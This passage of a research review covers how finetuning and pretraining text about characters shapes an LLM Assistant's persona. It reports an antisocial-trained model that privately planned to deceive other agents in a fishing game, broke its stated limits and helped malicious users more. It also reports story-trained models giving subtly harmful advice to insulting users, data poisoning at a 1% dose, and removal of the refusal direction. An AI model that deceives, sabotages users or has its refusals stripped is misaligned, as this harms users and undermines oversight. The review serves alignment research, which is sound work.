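The negation test rules out familiar words as the explanation, since a claim and its negation share nearly all their words. It can't rule out that the direction measures how likely a statement is, a possibility that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises for truth probes in general. Training on thousands of documents that assert a claim would make the claim likely and its negation unlikely, which would produce the same pattern.

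Only comparisons between claims within the same model are informative here. All four accounts of AI users scored closer to "true" in two control models than in the original, even though the controls were trained on unrelated stories about good and bad luck. A rise in one claim's score is therefore poor evidence that a model has come to believe it.

### Trusting a device but not a person

In the trust game, a model has $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. In some versions, the prompt included a record of the other player's ten previous exchanges. In others, a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The table gives the average number of dollars sent.

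| Who decides the return, and their record | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| AI user, generous | 6.0 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Device, generous | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Person, exploitative | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.08 |
| Device, exploitative | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.19 |

The antisocial model sent $0.08 to a person with an exploitative record and $7.19 to a device with the same record, so it was not just reluctant to send money. Sending the device $7.19 was still poor judgment, because the device was as bad an investment as the person. The bad record greatly affected how much the model sent to a person but had little effect on how much it sent to a device.

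The effect of the documents must depend on how the other player is described, because this pattern is hard to explain with a constant vector that makes the model generally gloomy or stingy.

### Expectations that don't match choices

In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model to predict how much it would get back if it sent all $10. For an AI user with no record, the antisocial model predicted an average of $7.04, a loss, yet it sent $3.01. The original model predicted $10.60, a small profit, but sent only $0.42. When an AI user had a generous record, the prosocial and antisocial models both predicted about $15, but the prosocial model sent more than twice as much.

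The questionnaire results don't predict the transfers either. Despite its low score for trust in people, the antisocial model sent an unfamiliar person $3.47, compared with $1.54 from the original. Some of this may be generosity rather than trust. In a version of the game where the other player couldn't return any money, the original gave a person nothing and the antisocial model gave an average of $3.02, though this varied widely between training runs.

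More evidence that a person was exploitative didn't always make the models send less money. The prosocial model sent nothing after seeing three exploitative exchanges, but $4.30 after seeing ten. The original model also sent more to a person with ten exploitative exchanges than to one with no record. The amounts are therefore a crude measure of trust, and the differences between models are more informative than any single amount.

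### Suspicion and assistance

The researchers also tested the models on 300 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. The antisocial model attributed hostile intent to 78% of the benign requests, while no other model, including the self-advancing one, did so for more than 2%. Documents about self-interest were therefore not enough to produce the suspicion.

In another condition, each request followed five others from the same user, which had either helpful or exploitative purposes. The other trained models suspected ambiguous requests 26 to 29 percentage points more often after an exploitative history than after a helpful one. The history made no difference to the antisocial model. It already suspected 99% of ambiguous requests, so an exploitative history could hardly raise the rate, but a helpful history did not lower it either.

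Despite being suspicious, the antisocial model helped more with malicious requests than the original did. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full assistance, it scored 0.27 on these requests, compared with 0.03 for the original. It scored slightly lower than the original on benign requests, at 0.79 compared with 0.87. It also helped more when the user's history was exploitative. The documents may have made exploitation seem like the ordinary purpose of an assistant's work, or they may have changed the model's own character. Personality tests give some support to the second explanation, since the share of psychopathic answers rose from 2% to 96%.

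### The shared lake

The last main test was a fishing game for five agents. A lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. The agents choose their catches privately, then see one another's catches and talk. The trained models sometimes wrote articles instead of making moves, so before the game the researchers gave every model, including the original, a short round of reinforcement learning on tool use.

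Five copies of the original model sustained the lake for all 12 months in every run. None of the 15 groups with one antisocial agent and four originals lasted that long, and they averaged 3.7 months. The antisocial agent took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month. In every run, its private reasoning for that month included a plan to mislead the others, and it later exceeded its own stated limit in 32 of 39 cases. When a prosocial agent took its place, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

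In one private plan, the antisocial agent called the pursuit of an "unfair edge" the "central regularity" of its environment. The phrase "central regularity" also appears in the researchers' description of antisocial AI users, which was the basis for the documents. The model seems to have drawn on the documents while reasoning and extended a claim about chatbot users to people fishing on a lake.

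The game is weaker evidence about how the Assistant would treat users, because the model was playing a fisherman named Luke. The documents describe people as exploitative, so a model predicting what a person would do should behave exploitatively in that role. Asking the model to advise a user on how much to fish would test how it behaves as the Assistant. Document training may also have made the models worse at the game in general, since groups of five prosocial agents lasted the year in only six of 15 runs.

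### Changing the documents

Some of the documents about users also describe the assistant, for instance as a weapon for gaining an advantage. The model could have learned its behavior from those passages. Kumar and colleagues therefore generated a new antisocial corpus, using instructions and a filter to exclude descriptions of assistants. They trained another model on Tice and colleagues' pretraining text about misaligned AI systems.

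| Measure | Original | Antisocial | Assistant descriptions suppressed | Misaligned-AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the antisocial account | 6.7% | 97.8% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Sent to AI user, generous record | $5.99 | $3.66 | $7.25 | $7.68 |
| Sent to person, exploitative record | $3.93 | $0.08 | $2.09 | $0.71 |
| Sent to device, exploitative record | $3.64 | $7.19 | $9.35 | $1.19 |
| Alignment rating out of 100 | 84 | 23 | 30 | 85 |
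| Fishing groups lasting the year with one such agent | 5 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Suppressing the descriptions of assistants didn't remove the belief, the low alignment rating or the collapse of the lake, so those effects probably don't depend on the descriptions. However, the filter was imperfect, and a few documents still described AI systems as built for manipulation. The transfers changed more. The low transfer to AI users with a generous record disappeared, so that result may have depended on something in the original documents other than the users' motives.

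Training on text about misaligned AI did not reproduce the pattern. The model sent little to either a person or a device with an exploitative record, and it never planned to mislead anyone in the fishing game. But its alignment rating didn't fall, so this corpus changed the model's character less. A corpus about AI that lowered the rating to around 23 would be a fairer comparison.

The stories about luck tested whether any gloomy text would have the same effect. The model trained on misfortune sent less money than the original but did not adopt the antisocial account. It described users as manipulative 4% of the time, compared with 36% for the antisocial model. Each luck corpus was used in only one training run, on Qwen, and neither model gave usable results in the fishing game.

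### One percent of the tokens

The researchers also mixed the antisocial documents with ordinary web text. When these documents made up 1% of the tokens, the model endorsed the antisocial account 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. That 1% was only about 130 documents, each seen roughly three times. A model can therefore start endorsing a description that makes up only a small part of its training data.

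The evidence that a 1% dose changes behavior is weaker. The model sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 at that dose and $3.51 when all the documents were antisocial, and the transfers did not follow the dose as consistently as endorsement did. One percent of a short finetuning run is also far less text than 1% of a commercial model's pretraining data, and it comes much later in training.

### Limiting drift from the Assistant

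If the documents worked by changing the model's character, restoring the character should weaken their effect. All four kinds of training moved Qwen away from its default along the Assistant axis, and the antisocial documents moved it furthest. Kumar and colleagues tried to limit this drift with activation capping, a method from *The Assistant Axis*. It replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0),$$

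where $v$ is a direction of length 1 pointing toward the Assistant and $\tau$ is a minimum. With a minimum of 5, an activation that measures 3 along the axis rises to 5, and one that measures 8 stays the same. In the original study, capping several layers cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing the models' performance on other tasks.

Here it had almost no effect on how much the models endorsed their documents. Across a mixed set of trust games, the average transfer fell from $5.78 to $5.55 in the prosocial model and from $4.01 to $3.29 in the antisocial one. The gap between them grew from $1.77 to $2.26, whereas an explanation based on drift predicts that it would shrink.

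The cap was active at more than half of the positions measured at the end of the prompt, so the result wasn't simply due to an inactive cap. But the cap acted only in layers 46 to 53, and the drift could already have affected the choice in earlier layers. The researchers also used minimums calibrated on the original Qwen. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages, and they may not suit a heavily finetuned model either.

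### Directions that track the effect without producing it

The Assistant axis measures only how far a model is from its default character, so the researchers also compared the average difference in activations between the prosocial and antisocial models with directions for 275 roles and 240 traits. The prosocial end resembled the caregiver, the optimist and the altruist, and the antisocial end resembled the saboteur, the spy and the hacker. The strongest matches had cosines of about 0.3 to 0.4 in size, where 1 would mean identical directions. Random directions seldom exceeded 0.05.

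The researchers then steered the models along a direction that combined the roles and traits. They pushed the original model toward each trained model, and each trained model back toward the original, by up to twice the natural difference between the prosocial and antisocial models. Transfers changed by at most $0.09, compared with a natural gap of $1.66, and endorsement hardly changed.

A direction can track a behavior in this way if both result from the same training. The researchers measured the difference while the models were writing answers, and a model that writes cynical answers will have activations typical of cynical text, whether or not those activations cause it to send less money. The match was also partial. Even at a cosine of 0.41, a single character direction accounts for only about 17% of the squared length of the difference between the models.

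Steering with the whole difference instead of its character-like part would be a useful next test. If that closed the gap in transfers, researchers could look for the cause in the part left after removing the character directions. If it didn't, the effect might depend on changes only at certain words, such as "person" or "user", which an average over whole answers would blur.

Emotion gave a similar result. Using comments that people had labeled with emotions, the researchers built a direction that separates anger, disgust, fear and sadness from joy. The prosocial and antisocial models differed by about 3.6 standard deviations along this direction, yet steering by up to four times that difference changed transfers by at most $0.13. Much stronger steering had larger effects and eventually reversed the order of the two models, but the reversal took about 80 times the natural difference, so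 it is weak evidence about what the documents had done.

These results count against the changed-character account for two outcomes, the models' stated beliefs and the money they sent. The researchers did not report steering the models on the fishing game, the requests with hidden motives or the personality tests, so a change of character could still explain why the antisocial model lied about its catch or was willing to help malicious users.

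### A second model

Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with OLMo 3.1 32B, another open model. This model also adopted the account in its documents, but the internal evidence was weaker. The truth direction from the original OLMo separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 in the original model but only 0.70 to 0.84 in the trained ones. All four accounts lay further toward "false" in the trained models than in the original, though the account each model was trained on usually moved least.

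For OLMo, the direction was also unreliable when the statements appeared in a chat, with an AUC of 0.79 even before training. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, also found that truth directions carried over poorly to longer conversations. The evidence that OLMo represents its account as true therefore comes from statements shown on their own, while the behavior appears in longer prompts.

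The behavior was broadly similar. With no record, the prosocial OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 and the antisocial one sent $1.10. The original sent $2.30, so the antisocial documents lowered transfers, whereas in Qwen they had raised them. The amounts sent again did not follow the predicted returns. The prosocial OLMo predicted slightly less back than the antisocial one but sent three times as much.

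After an exploitative record, the antisocial OLMo also sent more to a device ($3.50) than to a person ($1.50), but the difference was much smaller than in Qwen. The prosocial OLMo sent the device $6.50, so the antisocial model was less trusting of devices than the prosocial one, unlike in Qwen.

In the fishing game, no group with one antisocial OLMo lasted the year, while seven of 15 groups with one prosocial OLMo did. But groups of five original OLMo agents lasted in only three of five runs, and groups of five prosocial agents never lasted. Because the original OLMo was already poor at sustaining the lake, the collapses in OLMo groups are weaker evidence about the documents' effect than those in Qwen groups.

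## Which described characters the Assistant takes after

The model trained on antisocial documents about AI users deceived the other players in the fishing game and helped more with malicious requests than the original model did. In both respects it behaved somewhat like the people in those documents, which is easier to explain if the model bases the Assistant partly on people and not only on AI systems. Experiments published in 2026 varied the characters in the training text to find out which ones the Assistant takes after.

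### The persona selection model

The fullest version of the changed-character account is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training narrows down which of them the Assistant is. Each training example serves as evidence. If a certain kind of character would give the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, that kind gains weight, and characters who would have answered differently lose it. One can write this as Bayes' rule,

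$$P(c \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c),$$

where $c$ is a candidate character.

Suppose a model starts with a weight of 99% on a conscientious Assistant and 1% on a malicious one. Suppose a conscientious programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of programs and a malicious one in 50%. After two examples of insecure code, the malicious character's weight rises to about 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, and the weights would not have changed. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting this way.

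On this view, a description of the Assistant is more evidence of the same kind. Marks and colleagues also expect text about AI in general to matter. A model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, and they expect it would then draw on AI characters from its training data, including bad ones such as HAL 9000. When someone started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

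The Assistant takes after human characters too. When asked why people crave sugar, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". But the persona selection model does not specify how much a story about an unrelated person should affect the Assistant. Marks and colleagues also allow that the Assistant varies between conversations and that its character may not explain everything an AI system does, so a single surprising result could hardly refute their model.

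### Helpers who turn harmful when insulted

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested the influence of human characters directly. A language model wrote dialogues in which one person asks another for help, then added narration to turn them into short stories with no AI characters. The researchers finetuned chat models on examples in which a user asks for a story and the Assistant supplies one of these.

In the first experiment, the team finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about a helper giving advice. In 100 of them, the person asking for help became insulting partway through, and the helper stayed friendly in tone but gave subtly harmful advice. In the rest, the helper gave good advice throughout. An automated auditor then played a user seeking advice in 12 situations that the stories had not covered, and either stayed polite or insulted the Assistant midway.

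The finetuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. In one example, it gave cautious advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. The first model had therefore learned to give harmful advice, and to give it only to rude users, from fewer than 2% of its training stories.

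These stories demonstrate the behavior. The helper says the harmful words, and because the Assistant writes the story, those words appear in the Assistant's turn during training. The experiment shows that a model can transfer a demonstrated behavior from a fictional person to the Assistant, but it does not test the effect of descriptions.

The results were harder to interpret for Kimi-K2.6, another chat model, because it sometimes gave rude users harmful advice even without the sabotage stories. It treated the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice and reversed that advice. Still, the rate of harmful advice rose with the share of sabotage stories. To check whether GPT-4.1 was also just giving in to the auditor, the researchers repeated the GPT-4.1 test with fixed user messages and found a similar pattern.

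### A preference shown only through body language

The next experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes closer to testing description alone. The helpers gave correct, willing advice on two kinds of task, working with spreadsheets and comforting people in distress. Only the narration hinted at how the helpers felt. In one story, a helper's fingers stop mid-keystroke when someone mentions spreadsheet ranges. Two other models screened the stories, and the team dropped a story if either model judged that its narration stated a preference outright.

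The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each kind and asked it to choose between tasks. They also tested a pair of tasks that did not appear in the stories (logic puzzles and finding comforting books or films). The table gives the average probability that the model chose the first task in each pair.

| Training | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
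| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

No character in the stories chooses between tasks, so the model could not have copied the choice from them. The preference for spreadsheets also extended to logic puzzles, though the dislike barely did. A second pair of subjects, Latin and botany, gave similar results, as did GPT-4.1.

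The model may come to treat spreadsheets more or less favorably because the narration's language around them is pleasant or unpleasant, which is a simpler explanation than the Assistant adopting the helper's taste. Researchers could test this by giving the same body language to the person asking for help. If the Assistant's preference changed just as much, the model would be responding to the tone around spreadsheets and not to the helper's attitude.

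### Bees for one character, crows for another

To compare the influence of different characters, the researchers gave each type a harmless, recognizable quirk. In half of the 8,000 training stories, the helpers were polite and began talking about bees when told not to do something. In the other half, the helpers were dismissive and talked about crows in the same situation. The researchers then told the finetuned Assistant not to do something and recorded whether it brought up bees or crows. They also trained models with the two quirks swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

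*Story Imprinting* reports that the Assistant picks up more from characters who resemble it, and calls this the affinity effect. The Assistant adopted the polite helper's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10%. It also adopted the polite helper's quirk more often than those of sarcastic helpers or saboteurs. The result was similar with a different trigger and with pirate speech and Shakespearean English as the quirks. The gap was smallest, about 30% to 20%, when the other character was a polite person who asked for help instead of giving it.

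The model had learned both quirks. When a system prompt told it to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's quirk. Sarcastic and sabotaging personas also took on the matching characters' quirks. In a further test, the rival helper was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. As the system prompt asked for more of these features, the model generally showed the rival's quirk more often and the ordinary helper's less often. A fixed association between "don't" and bees could not produce this pattern, because the quirk changed while the trigger's wording stayed the same.

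To test whether the effect depended on the Assistant having written the stories, the team trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a model without post-training, on the stories as plain text. They used sample dialogues to prompt it to play either a helpful or an unfriendly character. The results were largely the same. But transfer became much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling pretraining data, so a few such stories in a real training corpus may have little effect.

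### The university on the coffee cup

Polite and dismissive helpers differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers wrote stories with a blank in place of the helper's university and filled in the name last. The name appeared five to eight times per story, on objects such as sweatshirts, cups and diplomas, and played no part in the plot. Some helpers had ties to universities like Yale or MIT, and others to universities like the University of Northern Iowa. When someone said they were confused, one group of helpers made comparisons to otters and the other to octopuses.

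GPT-4.1 adopted the elite-university helpers' quirk 49.6% of the time and the other helpers' quirk 21.7% of the time. Developers don't train assistants to think of themselves as university graduates. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the Assistant may resemble elite-university graduates incidentally, because it is a technical expert on many subjects, or that representing it as one of them may have improved the model's performance during post-training. The paper also mentions that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have gone to university.

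In a related experiment, characters argued over whether to put future generations or people alive today first. When the elite characters favored the future, 54.8% of the trained GPT-4.1's open-ended answers did too, compared with 27.5% when the universities were assigned at random and 21.1% when the elite characters favored the present. When choosing between charities, the model picked the future-focused one 71.8%, 69.2% and 44.8% of the time in the same three conditions. The original GPT-4.1 picked it only 16.3% of the time, so training on these debates greatly changed the model's choices even when the universities were assigned at random.

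The model might be deferring to prestigious sources. The researchers doubt this, because famous names made little difference in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. But these stories, like the reliable and unreliable tags, contrast two groups within one training set, where the source may matter more. Deference doesn't explain the comparisons to otters well, because such a comparison contains no claim to believe, but it could explain the moral positions.

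### Does this conflict with persona selection?

*Story Imprinting* argues that its results complicate the persona selection model in two ways. First, a story about two people gives no direct evidence of who the Assistant is, so it should not make any candidate character more or less likely. Second, talking about bees after being told "don't" is an arbitrary habit, so pretraining probably supplied no character with that habit for the language model to select.

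The researchers propose a looser account, in which the model's internal state just after the trigger reflects the whole situation, including how the speaker has behaved so far. Training links that state to the quirk. In a chat, the quirk appears to the extent that the model's state resembles the one in the stories, and an earlier display of politeness or expertise increases the resemblance. In this account, the Assistant is one more speaker, and there is no separate step in which the model infers who it is.

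Defenders of persona selection have a good reply to the first objection. The probability that the Assistant shows a behavior $b$ depends on two things,

$$P(b) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(b \mid c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the weight on each kind of character and $P(b \mid c)$ is how likely that kind is to show the behavior. Insecure code changes the weights. Stories about polite helpers can instead change what the model expects of polite helpers, and the Assistant, being one, changes with them. If the Assistant were 80% polite helper and 20% dismissive one, and each kind showed its own quirk 60% of the time, the model would mention bees in 48% of conversations and crows in 12%. A system prompt that reversed the weights would reverse the quirks. I.e., the affinity effect needs no new principle.

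They could answer the second objection by saying that the persona selection model already allows training to add to a character. Marks and colleagues give the example of the syntax Claude uses to call software tools. No character from pretraining knows this syntax, but on their view the model learns that the Assistant does. The model could learn in the same way that a familiar character has a habit of mentioning bees.

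In a preliminary result, the Assistant did not take significantly more from the researchers' stories about AI characters than from their stories about human ones. If being an AI were central to how the model represents the Assistant, the AI characters should have influenced it more. Helpfulness and expertise may matter more than being an AI, which would fit the finding that the Assistant axis exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters.

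For these replies, however, persona selection and the looser account predict nearly the same results. They differ on whether other traits should change too. A person who secretly harms anyone who insults them is probably vindictive in general, so a model that had revised its idea of the Assistant's character should also approve of revenge or report holding grudges. These changes wouldn't necessarily follow if the model had only linked an internal state to a behavior. Having polite users ask the model about revenge would therefore be a better test than more quirks.

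### Directions shared by Alex and the Assistant

None of these story experiments examined activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a model uses some of the same directions for fictional people and for the Assistant. The researchers studied 17 versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining.

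Early versions of the models can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them third-person descriptions, such as one of a man named Alex who "operates with intent to cause harm", and asked what Alex would do in a situation like finding a neighbor's wallet. They did the same with a description of a harmless Alex. They kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. To steer each model, they used the difference between the two sets' average activations, scaled to the typical size of an activation in that model.

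The method already worked after 0.22% of pretraining. Directions taken from the model that early could make the finished chat model more malicious or sycophantic, even though their cosine similarity to the corresponding directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Malice reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, but humor had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

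Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training draws out characters the model already has instead of creating them. Their results make it less surprising that stories about people can affect the Assistant, because steering the model toward a malicious Alex also makes the Assistant malicious. But steering shows only that a direction is sufficient to produce this behavior, and the activations come from text in which Alex acts, so they reflect both the description in the prompt and the behavior the model wrote for him. The study also did not train models on descriptions. The experiments on AI users did, and in those, steering along character directions hardly changed how much money the models sent.

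### Pretraining on text about AI

If the Assistant draws on the AI characters in its training data, changing those characters before post-training should change the Assistant. Tice and colleagues tested this most directly. They added synthetic documents about AI systems that choose well or badly. They also trained a model on 500 billion tokens from which they had filtered most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The model trained on the filtered data chose the harmful option in 31% of the main questions, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered data. On questions with no matching synthetic documents, the rates were 22% and 40%.

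Ordinary writing about AI therefore seems to make these models choose worse, but the scores are not good evidence that any of them is inclined to do harm. Each question has two options, and the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that ignored the content would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% and the 51% after documents about bad choices are both close to that. The 9% after documents about good choices is far below it, so it is much stronger evidence that text about AI can shape a model's choices.

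After post-training, however, the model trained on the extra documents about bad choices chose the harmful option less often than the unfiltered model. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that text about malign AI makes the finished assistant more malign, but that was true only when the documents came late in training. Tice and colleagues suggest that an undesirable behavior may be easier to remove from a model that was trained on more examples of it. In terms of persona selection, post-training might be better at lowering the weight of a character that the model represents clearly.

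The documents about good choices also worked when they were added late. The finished model chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time when these documents appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% of the time when about a tenth as many were added in a last stage of one billion tokens. The study did not find that such documents prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned when it later trains on narrowly harmful data.

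All of the synthetic documents are about AI, so the study can't show that the characters needed to be AIs. Rewriting the documents with human employees who face the same choices would test this. *Story Imprinting* suggests that conscientious, knowledgeable employees would have much of the same effect, while a version of persona selection that gives special weight to AI role models predicts a clearly weaker effect. Tice and colleagues have released models that differ only in this data, so others could also look for the difference in the models' activations.

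### Attaching the Assistant to a ready-made character

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added the desired character to the pretraining data. They started from a constitution, a list of values such as honesty and respect for people's autonomy. A language model read the first part of a web document and wrote a first-person comment on it, guided by the constitution and often citing one of its articles. The researchers inserted these comments into about 10% of the documents, each after a marker for the assistant. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

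The comments fall between description and demonstration because they show a character judging what it has read but never answering a user. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens this way. They compared it with a model trained without comments and one trained with the same comments only at the end of pretraining. They then trained all the models on 300,000 conversations in which the Assistant expresses the same values.

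The team tested the models on questions with one answer that fits the constitution, and on moral dilemmas it had not used in training. In many dilemmas one option is risky, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial. The table gives the percentage-point advantage of the model with comments throughout over the one without.

| Test | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
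| Choosing the answer that fits the constitution | 2.8 | 11.5 |
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | 2.8 | 18.2 |

Minder and colleagues attribute the growing gap to "persona binding", in which pretraining creates a character with certain values, but the Assistant acquires them only when post-training attaches it to that character. To test this, they replaced the matching conversations with ordinary answers to the same prompts. In the dilemmas, using matching conversations instead of ordinary answers helped the model with comments much more than the model without comments, though the difference was much smaller on the other tests. Baines and colleagues looked for this kind of interaction between documents and later examples.

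The gap before post-training may be small only because the researchers gave those models the questions as plain text, which does not make clear that the answer should be the commenting character's. Putting the assistant marker before the answer would show whether the character already had the values, even though the model did not apply them by default.

In a second test, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave both models prompts for which that article was relevant. The model with comments still cited it at 21% of the usual rate, averaged over five articles, while the model without comments never did. The model with comments must have carried those citations over from pretraining. However, citing an article is closer to recall than to action, and the model without comments had no way to know that the article existed.

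Timing mattered more here than in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Comments added only at the end of pretraining made the model better at resisting attempts to trick it into helping with harmful requests, but did not improve its choices in the dilemmas. The documents from Tice and colleagues showed AI systems in situations much like the test questions, and a model could perhaps learn from such close examples late in pretraining. A general set of values may take longer to affect unfamiliar choices. Both studies trained only one model per condition, so some of the difference could also be due to chance.

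The most relevant result for descriptions comes from a smaller version with 1.7 billion weights. When the researchers rewrote the comments in the third person, the model did about as well on the constitution questions as one with no comments. This might mean that a character's own voice influences the Assistant more than text about values does. But the post-training conversations used the first person, so third-person comments matched them less well and may not have become linked to the Assistant. At this size, even the first-person version scored only 37%, compared with 26% without comments and 25% for guessing, and none of the versions did much better on the dilemmas. Repeating the comparison in the larger model, with third-person comments in both stages, would be more informative.

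The evidence from activations is limited to what the values do not depend on. Minder and colleagues found a direction $\hat r$ that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and drives refusals, then removed it from the weights that write to the model's activations,

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W,$$

so that those weights could no longer produce any component along it. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. The model with comments throughout pretraining also did worse on the constitution questions and dilemmas, but kept its lead over the others. Its values therefore don't depend entirely on the refusal direction. The tests make this result easier to get, because they compare the probabilities of fixed options and never give the model a chance to refuse.

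The lead also remained when the team replaced the chat format with a plain-text dialogue between a user and an assistant. This model's values therefore don't depend on the exact layout used in training, though the reward-model-bias features in Haiku might. But the new format still labeled the speaker as an assistant, so the result doesn't show that the model would apply these values when playing someone else.

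Minder and colleagues take their results as support for persona selection and write that post-training cannot install values that were absent from pretraining. Their comparison contradicts the strong form of that claim, because the matching conversations also improved the model trained without comments, on all three kinds of test. The experiments do support a weaker claim, that the same post-training has a larger effect when the model has already learned a character that fits it. Finding a direction for the commenting character before post-training, and suppressing that direction afterwards, would test whether the Assistant still relies on the character.
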